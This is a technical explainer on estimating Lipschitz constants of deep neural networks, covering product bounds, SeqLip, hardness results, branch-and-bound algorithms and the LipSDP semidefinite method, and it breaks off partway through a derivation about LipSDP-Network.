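# Lipschitz constants and derivative bounds of deep neural networks: how they are estimated and what learning theory does with them

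## What does the Lipschitz constant of a neural network measure?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The function's steepest part determines the constant, so it can be large even if the output changes slowly everywhere else. A function that grows steeper without limit, such as x² over all real numbers, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

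For a neural network, the constant measures worst-case sensitivity. If an image classifier has constant 10, then shifting any image by a distance of 0.01 changes the classifier's scores by at most 0.1. Robustness researchers use such bounds to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. In optimization, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient determines how large a step gradient descent can safely take. Generalization theory, which studies how well a network's performance on training data carries over to new data, uses the constant as a measure of capacity. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that a family of functions with small constants is less able to fit random labels, which limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

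### Networks, slopes and norms

A feed-forward network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to the result, and repeats. With three layers, and in the notation of Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, this reads

f(x) = M₃ ρ(M₂ ρ(M₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

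where the M's are the weight matrices, the b's are the biases and ρ is the activation. The most familiar activation is ReLU, the rectified linear unit: relu(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero.

For a function with one input and one output, the definition requires |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for every pair of points x and y. Geometrically, L is the steepness of the steepest line that joins two points of the graph. Networks have many inputs and usually many outputs, so the absolute values give way to norms, which are ways of assigning a length to a vector:

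‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The value of L depends on the choice of norms. For example, consider a function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a small image. If the distance between images is the largest change in any single pixel, the function's constant is 784, because every pixel can change by that amount at once. The constant is 28, the square root of 784, for Euclidean distance, and 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. A Lipschitz constant is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is stated. The norm is usually Euclidean, in which case the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The bias doesn't affect the constant because it shifts all outputs equally.

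### Why the largest Jacobian norm gives the constant

With derivatives, we can study the Lipschitz constant one point at a time instead of comparing all pairs of points, which would be infeasible for a network with thousands of inputs. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It describes how the network transforms very small displacements around x, and its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any of them. On a convex region, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region (strictly the supremum, since the norm may only approach that value).

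At any point, a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by about the Jacobian's norm times the step's length, so L cannot be smaller than that norm. L also cannot be larger than the largest Jacobian norm. Along the straight segment from x to y, each short piece changes the output by at most that largest norm times the piece's length, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance from x to y.

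The second half depends on convexity. Suppose a function is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, is 1 on the interval from 2 to 3, and is undefined in between. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, but points near 1 and near 2 are about 1 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states its version of the theorem for any open set, but the proof integrates along the segment between two points, which must lie inside the set. The balls and boxes around an input that are used in practice are convex, so they meet this condition.

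The chain rule turns the Jacobian of a network into a product. For the three-layer network above,

J(x) = M₃ D₂(x) M₂ D₁(x) M₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the activations at the current input. The weight matrices stay the same for every x; only the slopes vary. That makes the Lipschitz constants of the activations the first thing to settle. Luo and colleagues list these values, among others:

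| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/4 |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | about 1.1 |
| GELU | x · (normal distribution function at x) | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) | 1/2 (Euclidean norm) |

Two of these entries are corrections to older literature. Scaman and Virmaux gave the sigmoid a constant of 1. Its slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output between 0 and 1, and this peaks at 1/4. A constant of 1 is still a valid upper bound, but it is four times too large, so an estimate that multiplies the constants of ten sigmoid layers comes out about a million times too large from this cause alone.

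Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, has a longer history of wrong Lipschitz constants. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, lists several papers that assume 1 and one that reports 1/4. The second error is more serious, because a number below the true constant is not a valid upper bound. Nair's proof starts from the Jacobian. If the output probabilities are s₁, s₂ and so on, the Jacobian has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on its diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns obey the same limit, and a standard inequality extends the bound to the Euclidean norm and every other ℓₚ norm. With more than two scores, the Euclidean slope approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, because that would require an output of exactly (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0) and softmax never outputs a zero. With ten scores, two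 of them at 0 and eight at −20, Nair computes a slope within a ten-millionth of 1/2.

### The kinks of ReLU

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, so the corners of a ReLU network take up no volume in the input space. Away from them, the network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and all inputs with the same activation pattern have the same Jacobian, as *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) notes.

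At the corners, the standard tool is the Clarke Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975. At a point x, it is the set of matrices made up of all limits of ordinary Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU, this set is {0} at negative inputs, {1} at positive inputs and the interval from 0 to 1 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis showed that the earlier rule still holds when Clarke Jacobians replace ordinary ones: the Lipschitz constant on an open convex region is the largest norm among the Clarke Jacobians there, for any number of outputs and any choice of norms.

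In practice, one can often ignore the corners, where the network is not differentiable. The norm of an average of matrices is never larger than the largest norm among those matrices, so the maximum already occurs among the Jacobians at nearby smooth points. *LipBaB* (2021), an exact algorithm for ReLU networks, relies on this fact.

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes derivatives of networks, can still return a wrong derivative at a corner. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0. The error arises because two neurons switch at exactly the same input. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such coincidences occur only for a set of weights of measure zero, so a network with generic weights avoids this error, though a hand-built one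 may not.

### A small network with known constants

All of this is visible in a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

Below x = 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on, and the output rises with slope 1. Above 1, both are on, so the slope is 1 − 1 = 0 and the output stays at 1. The remaining activation pattern, with only the second neuron on, would give slope −1, but no input produces it, since a number above 1 is also above 0. The Lipschitz constant over the whole line is therefore 1.

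The function is constant on [1, 5], so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. At x = 1, however, the Clarke Jacobian is the entire interval from 0 to 1, because points just to the left have slope 1. Maximizing it over the closed interval [1, 5] would therefore give 1, which is wrong. The theorem applies to open regions. The open interval (1, 5) contains no corner, so the theorem gives 0 there, and continuity extends this result to the endpoints.

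### Global and local constants

The value 1 in this example is a global constant and the value 0 is a local one. A global constant applies to every pair of inputs, however far apart, while a local constant applies only to pairs within a stated region, typically a small ball around one input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, prefer local constants because a global constant has to hold even for distant inputs and may not reflect how the network behaves near the input of interest. However, a local constant is guaranteed to hold only within its region. Widening the interval from [1, 5] to [0.5, 5] raises the example's constant from 0 to 1, although the function is still flat on most of the interval.

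Usage of "local Lipschitz constant" varies somewhat. Nair, for instance, uses it for the limit at a single point, which is the norm of the Jacobian there. That norm is easy to compute, but Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, point out that it generally gives no meaningful guarantee, since the slope may be quite different a short distance away. In the example, the slope is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01.

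### Certified upper bounds and sampled estimates

Researchers usually can't compute the exact constant for a network of realistic size, so published figures approximate it from above or below. A certified upper bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true constant. A sampled estimate is the largest slope found at a set of tested points. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives the order as sampled value ≤ true value ≤ upper bound. In the example network, testing only the inputs −1 and 2 would give a slope of 1/3, and more testing could raise the estimate to 1 but no higher.

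Only the upper bound can support a safety guarantee, since an untested input may be worse than every tested one. The sampled value helps show how much an upper bound might be overstating. Some methods extrapolate from samples to a likely maximum, so their estimates can be too high or too low. Jordan and Dimakis compared estimates with the true value on networks small enough for an exact calculation. The largest gradient over random test points was 42% too low on networks that told handwritten 1s from 7s, and 33% too low on networks trained on synthetic data. CLEVER, which fits an extreme value distribution to sampled gradients, was 37% too low on the digits but 28% too high on the synthetic data. The certified methods, which guarantee an upper bound, were all too high, by between 39% and almost 1,000%.

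### Changes in the input and changes in the weights

Robustness requires an input-side bound, like those discussed so far, which limits how fast the output can change with the input while the weights stay fixed. During training, the weights change while the data stay fixed. A parameter-side bound limits how fast the output, the loss or its gradient can change with the weights.

A network's output can be insensitive to its input at a point but sensitive to its parameters there. With adjustable output weights, the example network is f(x) = v₁ relu(x) + v₂ relu(x − 1), where v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1 as before. At x = 5, small changes to the input do not change the output. The derivatives with respect to v₁ and v₂ are 5 and 4, so the Euclidean parameter-side constant at that input is √41, or about 6.4.

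The derivatives with respect to inputs and weights are nevertheless linked. A linear layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so each appears in the derivative with respect to the other. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, multiplies the gradient at the layer's output by the weights to get the gradient for the layer's input, and by the input to get the gradient for the weights. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses this link to connect input sensitivity with the course of training.

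Depth makes it harder to bound how fast a network's output changes with its parameters. In the two-layer product w₂w₁x, the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂x, which grows without limit as w₂ does, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all weights, even for one fixed nonzero input. Analyses therefore tend to assume that the parameters are bounded. For example, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves its Lipschitz bound in the parameters for networks whose weights are at most a fixed B in absolute value and whose input coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

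### The smoothness constant

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so analyzing it requires knowing how quickly that slope can change. The smoothness constant is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. On a convex region where second derivatives exist, it equals the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, just as the ordinary Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian. For a single weight w with prediction wx, target y and loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient is x(wx − y), and the smoothness constant is x².

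Smoothness can also be measured with respect to other variables, such as the scores fed into softmax. Softmax is the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), so Nair's value of 1/2 is also a smoothness constant for that function. The cross-entropy loss common in classification is this function minus the score of the correct class. Subtracting a linear term does not change second derivatives, so the loss has the same smoothness constant.

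A small Lipschitz constant does not imply a small smoothness constant. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but the loss ½(relu(w) − 1)² has no finite smoothness constant on any region that contains w = 0 in its interior. The gradient of this loss is 0 for negative w and w − 1 for positive w. Between w = −0.001 and w = 0.001 it changes by almost 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of about 500, and the ratio grows without bound as the two points approach 0 from opposite sides. Activations such as tanh and GELU have no corner and so avoid this jump, but in a deep network the smoothness constant still depends on how large the weights may become.

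## How loose is the product of layer norms, and why is the exact constant hard to compute?

The simplest certified upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant multiplies the constants of its layers. If one function stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 5, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 15. The chain-rule formula for the Jacobian gives the same result. The norm of a matrix product is never larger than the product of the norms, so for a three-layer network

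‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖M₃‖ ‖D₂(x)‖ ‖M₂‖ ‖D₁(x)‖ ‖M₁‖.

The slopes of ReLU are 0 and 1, so each diagonal matrix D has norm at most 1 and can be dropped from the bound. The remaining expression, ‖M₃‖ ‖M₂‖ ‖M₁‖, is the product bound. It does not depend on x, so it holds over the whole input space. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2014 paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

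Scaman and Virmaux also extended the rule, in an algorithm called AutoLip, to any function that automatic differentiation can handle. Many networks are not simple chains. A residual network, for instance, adds a layer's input to its output. Luo and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a residual layer with weight matrix W has a constant of at most 1 + ‖W‖. Even if every ‖W‖ is 0.5, the product bound for 20 such layers is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

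### Power iteration

The product bound requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix M, which power iteration estimates. It starts with a random vector v, replaces it by MᵀMv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component along the direction M stretches most soon dominates. The length of Mv then approximates the spectral norm.

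Suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and v starts with equal components along the two directions. The estimate is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. The estimate never exceeds the largest singular value, so a strict certificate has to allow for the remaining error.

A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix M is usually too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building M by computing MᵀMx as the gradient of ½‖Mx‖². Software such as PyTorch can compute that gradient by running the layer forwards and then backwards.

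### Why the product overestimates

In the example network f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), the first layer has weights (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The gap arises because the two layers stretch different directions. The first layer turns every change in x into a multiple of (1, 1). The second layer stretches (1, −1) the most and sends (1, 1) to zero, so the output doesn't change when both neurons are on. When only the first neuron is on, ReLU turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which the second layer maps to 1. A slope of 2 would require the activation to turn (1, 1) into (1, −1), but slopes between 0 and 1 can't reverse a coordinate's sign.

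The product bound is exact in a deeper network only if every activation layer maps the output of the direction that one weight matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Each layer where this fails makes the bound overestimate the Lipschitz constant by some factor, and these factors multiply with depth.

### SeqLip and other corrections for alignment

Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip to recover some of this loss. It first lets the slopes in the D matrices take any values between 0 and 1, whether or not an input produces them. The largest norm of the resulting matrix product is still an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this maximum is always reached with every slope at 0 or 1, but that checking all the combinations takes time exponential in the total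 number of neurons.

SeqLip makes the search smaller by splitting it up. The singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where V holds its input directions, U its output directions and Σ the factors by which it stretches them. SeqLip divides each inner Σ into two square roots and gives one to each neighboring activation layer; the first and last matrices keep theirs whole. The bound is then a product with one factor per activation layer,

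max over D of ‖S′ V′ᵀ D U S‖,

where U and S come from the matrix before the activation and V′ and S′ from the matrix after it. Each factor involves the neurons of only one layer. The example network has a single activation layer, so splitting loses nothing. SeqLip maximizes |σ₁ − σ₂| over slopes between 0 and 1, which gives the exact value, 1.

A layer of 20 neurons has about a million on/off combinations, which a computer can check one by one. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search by gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could compute both. But the search can miss the maximum and return a number that is too low, so its result is not strictly a certified upper bound.

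In an idealized case, SeqLip improves on the product bound by a factor of π per activation layer. Suppose each weight matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. If u is the leading output direction of one layer and v is the leading input direction of the next, the activation between them contributes the largest possible value of |σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + …|. This maximum is reached by setting σᵢ to 1 for products of one sign and to 0 for the rest. For random directions in a high-dimensional space, the remaining products add up to about 1/π, because the coordinates can be treated as independent normal variables, and the positive part of a product of two such variables has mean ½ · √(2/π) · √(2/π) = 1/π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its SeqLip bound would be π⁴, or about 97, times smaller than the product bound.

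Trained networks fall well short of this. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on data with two input coordinates, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

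At ten layers, SeqLip is about 8 times smaller than the product bound, while the idealized reduction for nine activation layers is a factor of almost 30,000. The directions in trained networks are not random, and the second singular value is often not much smaller than the first. For the image-recognition network AlexNet, the greedy version of SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million.

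Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet proposed another correction, which Pintore and Després extend to other norms. It replaces each D with ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z has norm at most 1, and expands the product. Some of the resulting terms multiply neighboring weight matrices directly, so the bound accounts for any cancellation between them. For the example network, the bound is ½(‖M₂M₁‖ + ‖M₂‖ ‖M₁‖) = ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is again exact. The number of terms doubles with each activation layer but does not depend on the width. One of the terms is always the product bound divided by 2 once for each activation layer, so this method can tighten the bound by at most a factor of 2 per activation layer.

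None of these bounds depends on the biases. If the second neuron of the example switches on at 0 instead of at 1, the network becomes relu(x) − relu(x), which is zero everywhere, but the product bound is still 2 and SeqLip still gives 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, generalize this example to d neurons with alternating signs. The product bound is always d, while the true constant can be 0 or d/2 depending only on the biases. A bound computed from the weights alone has to hold for the worst possible biases.

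### Overestimates in the literature

Researchers measure how loose the product bound is by dividing it by either a tighter certified upper bound, which can understate the looseness, or a sampled estimate, which can overstate it.

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 997.5 for one network and a tighter upper bound of 406.7, a ratio of 2.5. For a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the product bound was 727.1 and the largest measured slope was 19.28, a ratio of 38.

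Much larger gaps occur in deep networks. Kuang and colleagues cite evidence that the product is loose by factors ranging from about 100 to more than 10²⁰, the latter from a paper on semidefinite bounds. Even the largest figure is plausible because errors multiply across layers. If each activation layer loosened the bound by a factor of π, the total would reach 10²⁰ after about 40 such layers.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

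Computing the constant exactly would remove the looseness, but this is hard even for two-layer networks. If such a network has one output and its output weights are all 1, its gradient at any input is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum.

Suppose three neurons have weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The sum of all three is (0, 2), which has length 2. The sum of the last two is (−1, 2), which has length √5, or about 2.24. The product bound is 3. Whether a neuron lengthens the sum depends on which others are on, and n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets.

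Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof chooses the weights so that every on/off pattern occurs for some input. Finding the longest sum is then the same as maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

Approximating the constant can be hard too. Jordan and Dimakis encoded the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge, as a question about a ReLU network. They concluded that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. So no such algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 10, or even 1,000, for large networks in general. The theorem covers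 constants measured in the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms. It assumes that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be made true grows exponentially with the number of variables. This assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is stronger than P ≠ NP.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves the stronger result that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network within any factor is NP-hard in every ℓₚ norm. The proof passes the output of a two-layer network without biases through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and has Lipschitz constant 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. An approximation within any factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would reveal whether the two-layer network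 ever has a positive output, which is already NP-hard to decide.

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard to compute even when the network has few inputs. The function relu(2x) − 2 relu(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing n copies of it produces a zigzag with 2ⁿ linear pieces from 2n neurons. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses such zigzags to encode logical variables in a single number. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the constant within a factor smaller than 22/21 (an error of about 5%), even for networks with one input and one output.

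### Convex networks with few inputs

For two-layer networks, having few inputs does help. The n neurons divide a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ linear regions, and an algorithm can check each one. This takes polynomial time for fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. With 1,000 neurons and 10 inputs, nᵈ is 10³⁰. The problem would be fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm could solve it in time f(d) times a polynomial in n, where f can be any computable function and the polynomial's exponent does not depend on d.

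Computing the Lipschitz constant of a general two-layer ReLU network is not fixed-parameter tractable under standard assumptions. The proof relies on output weights of both signs, so it does not cover input-convex networks, which have no negative weights after the first layer. These networks therefore compute convex functions, and finding their minimum takes polynomial time. Researchers posed the complexity of computing their Lipschitz constants as an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory.

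*Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer is no for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, which includes the Euclidean norm. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, checking all the regions is essentially the best possible method. Several groups reached similar results independently, and an AI pipeline also produced a proof for the Euclidean case.

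The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ constants of a two-layer convex network are easier to compute than the Euclidean one, as the longest-sum picture shows. The ℓ₁ constant depends on the largest absolute value that a single coordinate of any sum can reach. For each coordinate, an algorithm can add up the positive and negative entries separately and keep the total with the larger absolute value. The ℓ∞ constant depends on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. An algorithm can try each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs and keep exactly the neurons that increase the signed total. The Euclidean length has no such finite list of directions to try.

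For convex networks, known algorithms approximate the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm to a relative error of ε in time that grows like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that, under a standard complexity assumption, no deterministic algorithm can reduce that power to a constant independent of d.

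### Exact algorithms

These theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use specially built weights. The constant may be easier to compute for a trained network, so exact algorithms try to rule out most activation patterns without checking each one. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP expresses the search as a mixed-integer program. Each neuron has a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, constraints connect these variables to the input and the gradient, and a standard solver maximizes the gradient's norm.

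*LipBaB* uses branch and bound instead. It starts with the whole input region and works out which neurons are always on or always off there. It then bounds the Jacobian norm by letting the remaining neurons take either state. At each step it splits the part with the largest bound, using linear programming to discard activation patterns that no input can produce.

In the example network, each neuron can be on or off over the interval [−1, 3], so the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the bound is 1. Splitting on the first neuron gives [−1, 0], where both neurons are off and the slope is 0, and [0, 3], where the slope lies between 0 and 1. Splitting [0, 3] on the second neuron gives [0, 1], where the slope is exactly 1. This matches the upper bound, so the search can stop.

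LipBaB works for any ℓₚ norm, and its upper bound is valid even if the search stops early. *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends the method from ReLU networks to all piecewise linear networks. It keeps both a lower and an upper bound, and always splits the subproblem with the largest upper bound. In both algorithms, the number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, and the *LipBaB* paper calls exact computation "almost infeasible" for large networks. Smooth activations such as tanh have no finite set of linear pieces to search, and Kuang and colleagues note that exact algorithms are known only for the piecewise linear case.

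### Training a network to fit its bound

Kuang and colleagues accept that the product bound is far too loose for an arbitrary network. They propose training networks for which it is accurate, by adding the bound itself to the training loss:

loss on the data + λ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖,

where the W's are the weight matrices and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty should tighten the bound relative to the true constant, rather than simply shrink both, because it acts only on the largest singular value of each matrix. The smaller ones can grow without being penalized until they are almost as large. The matrix then stretches all directions almost equally, so the alignment of neighboring layers matters much less. Kuang and colleagues prove a version of this for networks without activations. If a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the smallest possible product bound equals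 the true constant, 1, and the chain attains it exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. In their penalized MNIST network, the singular values did cluster near the largest.

The penalty also discourages needless rescaling. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 does not change the function. Doing this to the first neuron of the example network raises the product bound from 2 to about 1,000.

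Kuang and colleagues changed the activations as well, because activations with flat regions make the product bound loose. For example, if y = relu(1000x) and z = relu(−1000y), then z is always zero, but the product bound is a million. Their networks pass both the cosine and the sine of each neuron's input to the next layer. The squares of the two slopes add up to 1, so the two functions are never flat at the same point. These networks don't need biases, because trigonometric identities can absorb any shift into the outgoing weights.

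They tested the method on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and on MNIST. To check the bound, they ran 20 searches for the pair of inputs with the steepest slope between them:

| Dataset | λ | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0 | 179.2 | 105.7 | 1.69 |
| Iris | 0.01 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | 0 | 187.3 | 59.0 | 3.18 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

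The true constant lies between the two figures in each row, so the bound for the penalized MNIST network is at most 10% too high. The penalty also made the network itself less sensitive. Its upper bound of 5.69 is about a tenth of the steepest slope found in the unpenalized network. With the penalty, test error fell from 1.70% to 1.41%, and from 13.04% to 4.90% when an attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

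The MNIST network's bound was at most 3.2 times too high even without the penalty, so this experiment does not show that the method can tighten a bound that is thousands of times too high. Kuang and colleagues prove a guarantee only for networks with a single hidden layer of sines and cosines. For these networks, the product bound is too high by a factor of less than √2 times the condition number of the first weight matrix (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). In further experiments on deeper networks, most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the choice of activation. The absolute value function often gave the tightest bounds and the best fit, while ReLU gave the loosest bounds and the worst fit.

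The method also requires control over training, so it cannot improve the bound of a network that someone else has trained. In the paper's second version, the user chooses a target for the bound instead of a penalty strength, and the method adjusts the penalty every 200 steps to meet it. On MNIST, the sine-and-cosine networks met nine of ten targets between 10 and 100 and missed the other by 0.23%.

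## How does semidefinite programming tighten a global bound?

The only fact the product bound uses about an activation is that it never increases the distance between two inputs. SeqLip also uses the limits on the activation's slope, but its exact version searches exponentially many on/off patterns. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) instead turns the slope limits into a convex optimization problem. Its method, LipSDP, gives a certified upper bound in polynomial time.

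LipSDP is a semidefinite program, which means that it minimizes a linear function of some variables while requiring a symmetric matrix M to have no positive eigenvalue. The entries of M depend linearly on the variables. Equivalently, zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z. The values of the variables that satisfy this condition form a convex set, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

### From slope limits to a matrix condition

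Take any two inputs to the network. Suppose that between them a neuron's input changes by u and its output by v. If the activation's slope always lies between α and β, then v lies between αu and βu, so

(v − αu)(βu − v) ≥ 0.

For ReLU and tanh, α is 0 and β is 1, so the inequality becomes v(u − v) ≥ 0. It holds for any biases, because they cancel when one input is subtracted from the other. Activations that act on several neurons at once, for example by sorting them, need other inequalities. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends the method to activations of this kind.

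Now consider a network with one hidden layer, first weight matrix W₀ and second weight matrix W₁. If the input changes by a vector d, the inputs of the hidden neurons change by u = W₀d, their outputs change by some vector v, and the network's output changes by W₁v. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires that

‖W₁v‖² − ρ‖d‖² + Σᵢ 2λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and v, including combinations that the network can never produce. For the changes it does produce, every term of the sum is zero or positive. Dropping the sum therefore leaves ‖W₁v‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², which makes √ρ a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

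The left side is a quadratic expression in d and v. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, its matrix is

M = [ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ].

M depends linearly on both ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ for which M has no positive eigenvalue is a semidefinite program. The same method applies to deeper networks, except that the sum runs over all hidden neurons and the matrix gains one row and one column of blocks for each additional layer.

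In the example network, f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), both hidden neurons have input weight 1, so the input to each changes by d. With ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, the matrix has rows (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1). This is minus the outer product of (1, −1, −1) with itself, so the quadratic expression equals −(d − v₁ − v₂)². Because this is never positive, it certifies a bound of 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

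LipSDP's bound is never looser than the product bound. Syed and Hu (2025) show in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that one choice of multipliers satisfies the matrix condition with √ρ equal to the product of the spectral norms. In the example, this choice sets both multipliers to 2 and ρ to 4. The solver searches over all choices, including this one.

### How much looseness remains

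LipSDP ignores the biases, as the product bound and SeqLip do, so at best it approximates the largest Jacobian norm over all on/off patterns, including any that no input produces.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP's bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times that value. They also cite a proof that approximating a closely related matrix norm within any smaller factor is NP-hard, so a better polynomial-time method may not exist. Their guarantee does not extend to deeper networks.

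### The error in the original version

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. LipSDP-Network's result can be lower than the true Lipschitz constant, so it is not a valid upper bound, although it was supposed to be the most accurate of the three.

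The idea behind the pairs was that all neurons share the same activation. For a single input, two neurons occupy two points on the same curve, so the slope between those points also lies between α and β. But LipSDP compares two inputs, so it needs an inequality about changes:

(vᵢ − vⱼ)((uᵢ − uⱼ) − (vᵢ − vⱼ)) ≥ 0.

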